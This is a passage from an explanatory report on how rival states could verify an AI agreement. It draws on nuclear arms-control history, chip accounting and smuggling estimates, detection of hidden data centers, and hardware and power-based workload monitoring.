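The START treaties then brought inspections to long-range missiles, which both sides considered more sensitive. Each side declared where its missiles were, and the other's inspectors visited those sites to count and measure the missiles. Baker gives annual quotas of 10 to 28 inspections across the INF and START treaties. Both governments relied on satellites and spies, not inspectors, to search for secret sites. New START, the last of these treaties, expired in February 2026.

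The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It measures enough randomly chosen containers to have a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a plant under these inspections. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities elsewhere without the inspectors noticing, while under the IAEA's standard agreements.

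In the 1990s, the IAEA gained wider rights through agreements called Additional Protocols, which let it visit almost any location. Managed access applies to these visits too. At a location the state has not declared, inspectors first take environmental samples, and they may look around only if the samples don't settle the question. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at an adjacent site. The IAEA depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspicious sites.

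The Chemical Weapons Convention allows "challenge inspections," but Baker and colleagues note that there has never been one. The right to demand one might still deter cheating, but the record doesn't show whether governments would honor it when it mattered.

### Treaties without a way to check

The Biological Weapons Convention had no verification regime when states signed it in 1972. The Soviet Union joined and secretly ran a large biological weapons program for years afterwards. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little more by signing. The lack of verification did not prevent an agreement, but it meant that nobody could promptly show that the Soviet Union was cheating.

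In the 1990s, states tried to add a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a 2025 proposal for new AI institutions, the American drug industry lobbied against the protocol for fear of losing trade secrets. Daley also cites disputes over defensive biological research and export controls. A country may therefore refuse inspections to protect its companies as well as its armed forces.

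Unverified promises can hold when keeping them requires no sacrifice. In 2002, the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals under a treaty called SORT, which had no verification methods of its own. American intelligence agencies did not think they could confirm Russian compliance once the inspections under an earlier treaty had ended. They expected Russia to comply anyway, because it could hardly afford to keep the weapons. Baker quotes the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis as calling SORT "domestic political theater."

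### Where AI data centers fall

Some technologies are harder to inspect safely than others. Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley uses, compare them by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. When it is high, each inspection exposes more unrelated secrets. A missile silo is easy to recognize and has few other uses. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it may be in a factory full of trade secrets.

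Daley places AI data centers between the silo and the fermenter. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is about as easy to find as a silo because it fills a large building and needs a lot of power and cooling. But the work inside resembles the fermenter's, since the same chips may serve customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the military. Checking how many chips a country holds would depend mostly on what is visible, while checking what the chips do would take inspectors much closer to the country's secrets.

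The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American research institute, rejects the comparison between AI and weapons. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability and the contest as one over inputs such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. It considers arms control's methods of counting and capping unsuited to these inputs. But inspectors could count computing power and chip factories.

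Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a set amount of computation. To check the declarations, each country would want to know about the other's chips, network traffic and workloads. Each would also learn how fast its rival could mobilize computing power, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did national-security work. Remote monitoring would put fewer people inside the buildings, but AI makes it easier to draw conclusions from little data. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Combined with satellite images and data on hiring and power consumption, the reports might reveal when its next model was due. A rival could also store them and analyze them years later with better systems. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) had already argued that, in general,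 improved monitoring can make arms control harder if it also improves espionage.

Daley expects these pressures to reinforce each other. A government that fears exposure restricts its data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of exposure. During the test-ban debates, for example, scientists knew that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions that made this easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. Governments could not determine from the physics alone how much of the remaining risk to accept.

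Daley's main remedy is filterability. It should be technically possible to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. The INF factory sensor came close to this for missiles. Daley admits that whether it would work for data centers against a hostile state remains conjecture, and the research he cites on limiting disclosure covers only six narrow tasks. His feedback loop also rests on argument rather than observed cases. The opposite happened in the INF talks, where both sides became less afraid once the Americans asked for less, and a treaty followed.

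Baker reads the nuclear record more hopefully. For each main reason companies and states might resist checks built into AI chips, he asks whether a nuclear treaty succeeded despite a similar or greater difficulty. Concerns about secrecy seem manageable to him because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. He estimates that inspecting data centers would cause about as much expense and disruption as states already accept for nuclear plants, or less. The lack of precedent matters less if states begin with a limited system, as they did when they inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. All this depends on engineers first developing secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing what runs on them.

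This result is weaker than it may appear. Baker bases his reassurance on agreements that states reached, whereas Coe and Vaynman also study the ones they didn't. The precedent for handling each difficulty may come from a different treaty, but an AI agreement would face all the difficulties at once. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, but at most a few known attempts at serious violations. He wrote in 2023 that states would probably commit less to verifying AI agreements than nuclear ones, because they gave AI security a lower priority.

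### Is political will the real constraint?

Rivals may find a way to check an agreement if they want one, but may otherwise use inspections as an excuse to refuse it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, puts the question of whether adversaries will negotiate at all before the question of how they could enforce an agreement. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that Washington and Moscow used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), citing the strategist Colin Gray, doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. It adds that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the process. If so, better evidence of cheating would change little.

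In terms of Gan's game, the objection is that some rivals value a mutual pause no more than a race, in which case monitoring cannot help. Coe and Vaynman answer that arming always wastes something, so some bargain always leaves both sides better off, with concessions on other issues if necessary. They also argue that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy only because the inspections that would convince them are too dangerous to accept. The bargaining argument is plausible for battleships, but less so for a government that expects AI to give it lasting control over its rivals, because it may value that control more than any concession. Daley makes a similar exception for a leader that expects its advantage to be decisive.

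The best evidence that a general lack of political will cannot explain these refusals comes from governments that accepted one limit but not another at the same time. In the summer of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground, where they would have needed inspections. Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not aircraft, which they could not reliably monitor. However, the governments may have cared less about what they gave up, and their weapons designers may have been glad to keep testing underground.

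Other evidence supports the objection. The Soviet Union offered three inspections in 1960, withdrew them in 1961, offered two or three again in 1962 and withdrew those in 1963. Neither seismology nor the danger from spies changed that often. The INF case is hard to interpret because Soviet leaders reassessed the risk of inspections during the same years in which the Americans narrowed their demands. Still, the two sides argued about verification until the last stages of the talks, after they had agreed on the limits, which would be odd if verification had only been an excuse.

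For AI, Scher and Thiergart think that verifying many agreements is probably feasible, even if states need it very soon, but only with substantial political will. They add that although verification depends on political will, effective verification has also helped bring about agreements in the past. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. She rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. She rates a full inventory of the hardware in each data center as low in feasibility, because it would require a central body with the power to demand one.

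Baker advises building an incomplete system early and giving it the legal authority to expand quickly once governments want it to. In the nuclear case, policymakers greatly strengthened the IAEA's powers only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb despite the agency's inspections.

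## Can rivals account for each other's chips?

In compute accounting, inspectors add up the AI chips that factories have produced, subtract the ones they have located, and try to explain the difference. Some of the missing chips will have broken, some will be in warehouses, and some will exist only in faulty records, but a government may be hiding the rest.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats tracking new chips and finding existing ones as separate problems. If the parties track every new chip from the day an agreement begins, they have to search for a hidden stock only once, because nobody can add to it afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the parties to be able to track new chips even if dangerous AI comes to need far fewer of them, but they expect the search for existing chips to fail first.

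### Factory records

Factory records are a good place to start because chip production depends on so few factories. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips and dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors with access to these plants could record each chip when it was made and follow it through testing and packaging to a data center. They would need permission from the firms and from several governments, not just the two rivals.

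Outsiders can estimate production without that permission. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes the institute's estimates of how much processor, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use. Each component provides a check on the others. A designer that bought enough memory for a million chips but reported selling 800,000 would need to account for the other 200,000.

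These records show how many chips exist, but not where they went. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so older chips make up a shrinking share of the total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, argues that older chips will still matter, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips and not on their share of the world total. A hundred thousand hidden chips can train the same model whether the world has 20 million chips or 200 million.

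### Sales records and the missing million

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is the best public record of who owns the chips. Epoch builds it from chipmakers' financial reports, company announcements, analysts' estimates and the press. To add up different types of chip, it divides each chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. (These are probably H100-equivalents, since Epoch has described a million H100-equivalents as about 5 percent of its total.) Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China in general and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of this too, leaving on the order of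 a million chips unaccounted for, which they take as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

The bound is very rough, because reducing 4.5 million to about one million is a judgment and a bookkeeping error can be as large as the bound itself. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that Epoch had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, which inflated the "Other" category by around a million H100-equivalents until it corrected the error in April.

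The true figure could also be higher than the bound, because Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not where they are, and a chipmaker may record a sale when it delivers to a server assembler, before the final customer has received anything. According to press reports, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own catalog of the equipment at Megaspeed's sites listed about 86,000. Megaspeed was known to own the other 50,000, but the catalog did not show where they were.

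A government could do better than Epoch because it can demand the actual records. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales data from chipmakers, server companies and distributors, and comparing them with what owners declare. Foreign inspectors would check samples. They argue that even a classified program probably bought its chips through ordinary channels at some point.

This would be easier for Washington than for Beijing. Most of the sellers are American, so the United States can look up what they legally sold to Chinese companies, while China would have to ask for the same information about American buyers. China would also have far more chips to count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If those shares applied to the 20.2 million, a 99 percent complete count of the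 chips in the United States would still miss about 145,000. American companies do publish a great deal about their data centers, which gives China one advantage.

### Smuggled chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Its efforts to enforce them are the closest thing to a real test of chip accounting.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used two methods. In the first, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total down for false allegations and up for unnoticed smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000.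 In the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the amount each seemed to sell, which gave a median of 700,000.

The two results are reassuringly close, but they share some evidence, and the adjustment for unnoticed smuggling is mostly guesswork. Epoch assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is discovered.

Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

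Checks on the buyers have not always worked. In March 2026, American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues over a scheme involving $2.5 billion of equipment. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that they allegedly faked documents and deceived auditors. Even without deception, an audit can confirm only that the chips were in the building on the day of the inspection.

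Smuggling would complicate an agreement mainly by making a Chinese declaration hard to check. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so the government could probably find most of them if it wanted to declare them. But American inspectors would struggle to tell whether it had declared them, because they would have no reliable sales records to compare with the declaration, and the low and high ends of Epoch's estimate are 1.3 million H100-equivalents apart.

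### Chips made in China

China also holds the records of its own chip production. Huawei designs the country's leading AI chips, called Ascend, and the Chinese company SMIC makes them. By 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least judged by their chips' paper specifications, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

Outsiders can estimate this production only loosely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. For 2026, Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a range equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, which are newer and much faster than the H100. The gap between the two ends of that range is about 100,000 B300s, enough for a serious secret program. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for Chinese compute as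 lower bounds because information is so scarce.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of advanced memory limits Huawei's growth. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. An agreement that covered SMIC's factories would make it possible to count most of Huawei's chips, but China would have to let inspectors into one of its most sensitive industries.

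### Declarations and physical counts

MIRI's draft would require owners to declare any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, beginning with the largest. A declaration requires no foreign access and proves nothing by itself, but it makes cheating easier to prove. Once a government says it has declared all its large sites, any undeclared one that inspectors find is a violation, whatever its chips are doing.

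Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and count the chips. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors could easily recognize a large data center from inside by its racks of servers and specialized cooling. Inspectors would still have to identify individual chips and match them to sales records to avoid counting the same ones twice at different sites. Scher and colleagues also propose firmware updates that would make chips report their locations, but owners could decline the updates, and a determined state could probably defeat the security of current chips.

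A rival can roughly check a declared chip count without entering the site. Huawei runs an AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and can supply them with 170 megawatts. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and what is known about the chips. Epoch AI could also tell that one building was operating, because images from August 2026 showed colored streaks where the cooling fans were turning. A chip estimate like this would probably expose a false declaration of 20,000 chips, but not one of 75,000.

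### Searching for undeclared sites

Mapping data centers that nobody is hiding mostly takes effort. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's AI chips. Epoch then expanded the project, and by September 2026 its *AI data centers* put coverage at 44 percent of global AI compute, across 86 sites.

A site missing from every list is harder to find, especially if it is small. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, almost all of which turns into heat, so the site needs large cooling towers or chillers even though the building may cover only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of cooling towers looks odd from above. Smaller sites are less conspicuous, since 1,000 chips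 can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container.

For sites that nobody is trying to hide, the analysis by Koopmanschap and Barten comes to this:

| Method | Access needed | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Cooling equipment stands out | Resembles an ordinary commercial building | No distinctive sign |
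| Aircraft and drones | Permission to overfly, or covert flights | As above, in more detail | Still hard to distinguish | No distinctive sign |
| Electricity records | Help from power companies | Visible, but similar to some factories and cryptocurrency mines | Similar to large hotels and cold stores | Lost among millions of customers |
| People and documents | Varies with the source | Many staff, suppliers and permits | Fewer traces | Very few traces |

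The evidence for the 10,000-chip boundary is thin. It comes from a single open-source project, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find data centers below the boundary.

Electricity records are more useful for finding large data centers than small ones. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers drawing more than 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. That is probably an undercount, but inspectors could visit that many. But between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and many ordinary businesses use power just as steadily. A site that generates its own electricity wouldn't appear in a power company's records at all.

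Intercepted communications are of limited help, because the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building. Seismic and acoustic sensors might detect cooling machinery, even underground, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a government hiding a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge the seabed a less likely hiding place than land, largely because big training runs need constant hands-on repairs.

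Scher and colleagues place a similar limit on remote detection. For checking another country, they rate satellites and aircraft as very useful at 100,000 and 10,000 chips, somewhat useful at 1,000, and of no use at 100. They rate power monitoring as very useful at 100,000 and 10,000 chips and of no use at smaller sizes. But they rate sales records and whistleblowers as very useful down to 16 chips.

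That confidence in whistleblowers is hard to test. A data center needs builders, technicians, suppliers and researchers, and Scher and colleagues argue that even a carefully compartmentalized state project will involve many people who could talk. They also assume that governments will sign such an agreement only when fear of AI is widespread, which would give those people a reason to talk. Journalists do learn about large Chinese projects this way. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of about one gigawatt, which the press learned about from people familiar with it more than a year before it could open. But that project was commercial, and people working on a secret military one would risk far more by talking. A site with 1,000 chips also needs fewer workers.

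Most of these methods produce suspicions that someone has to confirm by going inside. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a data center. The parties would then have to accept inspections of undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such inspections, but no state has ever used that right.

### What a hidden cluster could do

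Whether a hidden site matters depends on how long it would take to do something forbidden. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, about 40 percent of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, ten thousand of them complete about 10^25 operations in a month (about 2.6 million seconds). The two thresholds considered here are 5 × 10^26 operations, taken as the size of a frontier training run, and 10^24, the much stricter limit in MIRI's draft.

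| Hidden H100-equivalents | Operations a month | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 | Time to reach 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^24 | 40 years | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10^25 | 4 years | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 10^26 | 5 months | 7 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 10^27 | 2 weeks | 42 minutes |

Satellites are nearly enough to stop a rival from secretly training a frontier model. A site small enough to escape them would need decades to train one, and a site with 10,000 chips would need four years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. The danger is a well-hidden site with about 100,000 chips. Satellites are less adequate for enforcing a limit of 10^24 operations, because a site that looks like a supermarket from above could exceed it in a month.

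These times depend heavily on the assumptions. The tables in MIRI's draft imply about 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, which is plausible with 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, 10,000 chips would finish the frontier run in 19 months, and 100,000 would finish it in two. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that frontier runs double in size every six months. At that pace, a frontier run would be four times as large after a year and take four times as long on the same chips. Better algorithms would shorten the times.

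Sales records put a bound on the total number of missing chips, but that bound is not reassuring by itself, because a million hidden chips could finish the run in two weeks. Satellite images also limit how many chips could be hidden in one place. A single site with a million chips would need about a gigawatt, as much as the largest data centers in the world, and would be visible in those images.

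The hidden site also has to go unnoticed for the whole run. In Gan's example, where the other side had 12 months to respond to a breakout, deterrence required 0.032 findings a month. A run on 100,000 chips would take only five months, so deterrence would require about 0.077 findings a month, more than the countries in the example would pay for. On those numbers, a larger hidden cluster is easier to find but in one respect harder to deter, because it finishes sooner.

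### When the chips are in many places

A government could also divide its hidden chips among many sites. Training across distant sites is harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to become easier with methods that need less communication. Each site could then be small enough to look ordinary, while together they held enough chips for a large training run.

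Dividing the chips among many sites can make the whole program easier to find in some ways. Suppose a government splits 100,000 chips among 100 sites, and inspectors have a 5 percent chance of finding each site. If those chances are independent, inspectors have a 99.4 percent chance of finding at least one. The sites would also need more staff, more buildings and reliable connections between them, which create more opportunities for a leak.

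Finding one undeclared site might not reveal how many chips are hidden elsewhere, though. A government caught with 1,000 undeclared chips could call it an oversight by a local company, and inspectors would have no direct way to know about the other 99,000. If the chips' sales had been recorded, comparing those records with the declared chips would still reveal the full shortfall. But there might be no shortfall to find if the chips were smuggled in or came from a domestic factory that inspectors had never visited.

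## Can they tell what declared chips are used for?

Counting the chips in a data center does not show whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. The government or company that runs the site, the Prover, could show how it uses them by giving the Verifier full access, but that would expose its code, training data and model weights. The Prover therefore has to show that it did not carry out a forbidden training run, while revealing as little as possible about what it used the chips for.

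The party being verified would first declare what its chips have been used for. The Verifier would then check that the declared work really ran, that it complied with the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. The last check is the hardest, because a chip can alternate between two jobs every few seconds.

### Inspectors and logs

Inspectors need little new technology. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, if a government let them in, inspectors could almost immediately count chips, examine them for tampering, audit security and install cameras. They might also find that a site's chips are the wrong type for a large training run, or too few. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates the maturity of 20 mechanisms. Of the six for verification, Ansari rates only physical inspection as ready for use.

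Inspectors would also want logs showing which jobs a chip has run. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power and network use for billing. But an operator could falsify its logs to hide a training run.

Scher and Thiergart point out that access can replace missing technology. For example, a chip that reports its own location has to resist attempts to steal its secret key, whereas an inspector can go and look at the chip. But inspectors may also learn about the building, its equipment and the other work done there. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centers away from sensitive military equipment, so that they can later admit inspectors at less risk. Governments that accept this exposure can have some verification now, without waiting for engineers to build the alternatives.

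### Recomputing a sample of the work

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the record of a training run. As Ansari describes it, firmware on each chip would periodically save a snapshot of the model's weights and compute a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the data. The hash commits the Prover to the snapshot without revealing it. Inspectors would later sample some chips, and the Prover would produce the full training record for each. A computer would then rerun the training from one snapshot and check that the result matched the next.

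Checking a sample of chips can be enough because a large training run needs many of them. If a tenth of a site's chips were secretly used for such a run, a random sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of those chips.

Repeating the computation requires the code, data and weights. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but judged them too inefficient at this scale. He instead proposed repeating the computation on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Inspectors would learn only whether the record matched, but anyone who broke into the cluster could steal everything the Prover had sent there. Both sides also have to trust the firmware that takes the snapshots.

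Repeating a computation honestly may not give exactly the same result. Chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If the Verifier tolerates small differences, a cheat can hide information in them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, report that the problem is shrinking for inference. Many systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same, and in April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that achieves this for a frontier model, supposedly with little loss of speed.

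### Records from the chip or from the network

Some AI chips can already sign statements about the software they run, a process called attestation. Each Nvidia H100 contains a secret key set at manufacture. At startup, the chip checks that its firmware has a valid signature and can then issue a signed report. In principle, a Prover could use such reports to show that a training run stayed below a limit, without disclosing the model or the data.

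The Verifier has to trust that nobody has extracted the key. MIRI warns that current chips are not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker, who could use a stolen key to send false reports. Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly broke SGX, an older Intel technology for protecting computations. Ansari also cites a 2025 report that Nvidia's protections did not yet work across several chips at once, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this.

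Rivals also have to trust the manufacturer. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. The US government would have to rely on reports from chips that Huawei designed, and the Chinese government on reports from chips that Nvidia designed.

Cankaya and colleagues propose keeping the record outside the chip. In their design, every cable between a data center and the outside world passes through a gateway that hashes the traffic. The Verifier receives only the hashes, and the Prover stores the data. Later the Verifier picks some hashes, and the Prover has to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers repeat the computation. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because optical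 splitters give each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends.

This gateway is meant to stop the Prover from getting the results of a hidden training run out of the building. It wouldn't reveal the run itself. Even keeping the results inside is difficult, because the Prover could hide about 0.1 bits of information per token (a word or part of one) in the wording of a model's answers. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Repeating the computations exactly would prevent most of this leakage. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the building had no other cable or transmitter.

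Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. As of June 2026 they had a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second.

### Measuring electric current

A sensor on the power supply works without the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded it for five seconds at a time. Their program learned to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work, and was right 97 percent of the time on AI models that were not in its training data. Training stands out mainly because the chip draws less power while it updates the weights, a step limited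 by memory speed.

They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The program detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, even when it had no examples of the disguise being tested. The fourth mixed small weight updates with long stretches of decoy inference, and the program detected it only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. A second test for the brief dip in power during each update raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a cheater would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time.

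*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. The Verifier records the chip doing its declared work, then looks for anything different. On one H200, the method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test did not include the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect, and the monitored model had only 168 million parameters.

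The method's weak point is the recordings that set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of these recordings, the method stopped detecting the best-hidden training run. It still raised no alarms on honest work, so the Verifier would not have noticed the added training. Inspectors therefore must be present when the recordings are made and able to confirm that nothing else is running, which brings back the need for access. Recordings from a single day aren't enough. In one check, the method relied on them and flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days.

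False alarms could also be a problem at scale. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for thousands of chips behaving oddly together, as they would in a frontier training run, but neither experiment tested more than one chip.

Current measurements are much weaker evidence of how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the equation

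*P* = *rF* + *P*₀.

*P* is the power the meter shows, *F* the number of operations per second, *r* the energy each operation takes and *P*₀ the power for everything else, such as cooling. The operator controls *r* through the voltage, the number format and even the values it multiplies. It can run the declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. If the declared work uses a fraction *h* of the machine's capacity, the energy budget leaves room for hidden work of up to

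*h*(*r*_high − *r*_low)/*r*_hidden + Δ*E*/(*r*_hidden *C*),

again as a fraction of capacity. *r*_high and *r*_low are the most and least energy a declared operation might take, *r*_hidden is the least a hidden one might take, Δ*E* is the uncertainty about the other energy use, and *C* is the number of operations the machine could perform in the period. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

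On Nvidia A100 chips, hidden work could reach 116 percent of capacity in the worst case, which assumes that every uncertainty favors the cheat at once. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. A schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work still hid at least 41 percent. When the Verifier could rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent.

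Suppose the same fractions applied to a declared site with 100,000 H100s, running at the speed assumed earlier for hidden clusters. At 41 percent, the operator could secretly complete a frontier training run in about a year. At 5.9 percent, that would take seven years, but the operator could still exceed the much lower limit in MIRI's draft treaty within a week.

The Verifier has to trust its probe and protect it from tampering, which probably requires a permanent presence at the site. The probe could also expose the Prover's secrets, because attackers have used similar signals to recover the structure and weights of AI models. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their method worked almost as well with 256 times fewer measurements per second, so inspectors might be able to use a slower probe that reveals less.

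### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could instead try to make a large training run impractical by slowing the exchange of data between chips, without monitoring the work. One proposal would let each chip communicate quickly within a small approved group and slowly with chips outside it. Ansari mentions a version from a US government request for comment with a cap of one gigabyte per second. Inspectors would have to trust the cabling or the device that enforces the cap, but they would learn almost nothing about code, data or weights.

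A cap only rules out fast communication, and developers are learning to train without as much of it. Startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. In one run, INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronized only once every 38 minutes. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether the technique can keep up with them. Ansari found no published calculation of a cap that would stop frontier training and still permit legitimate scientific computing.

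### What is ready and what still has to be built

Ansari's ratings, from April 2026, rest on published work. "Near-term" means that a method needs engineering but no fundamental research.

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Ready |
| Identifying workloads from power and network data | Ready if the operator cooperates, near-term if it tries to evade |
| Limits on links between chips | Near-term in external equipment, speculative inside the chip |
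| Attestation | Near-term using commercial technology, needs research to resist a state |
| Recomputing training records | Needs research |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research |
| Training that starts only with several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature, and identifies a lack of systematic tests against operators who try to evade detection. The later current-probe experiments are a first step toward filling that gap, but a treaty would have to cover clusters of many thousands of chips.

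Harack and colleagues, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025, were more optimistic despite making pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could train across many small sites with little loss, that better algorithms would quickly reduce the number of chips needed, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover even that work.

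On those assumptions, Harack and colleagues found that states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project, as well as agreements to share chips or knowledge of AI risks if the giver could tolerate the risk of misuse. States could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even then. The many agreements they consider verifiable today are therefore mostly agreements to share something. Two racing countries would need an agreement to hold back, and verifying that depends on the equipment still to be built.

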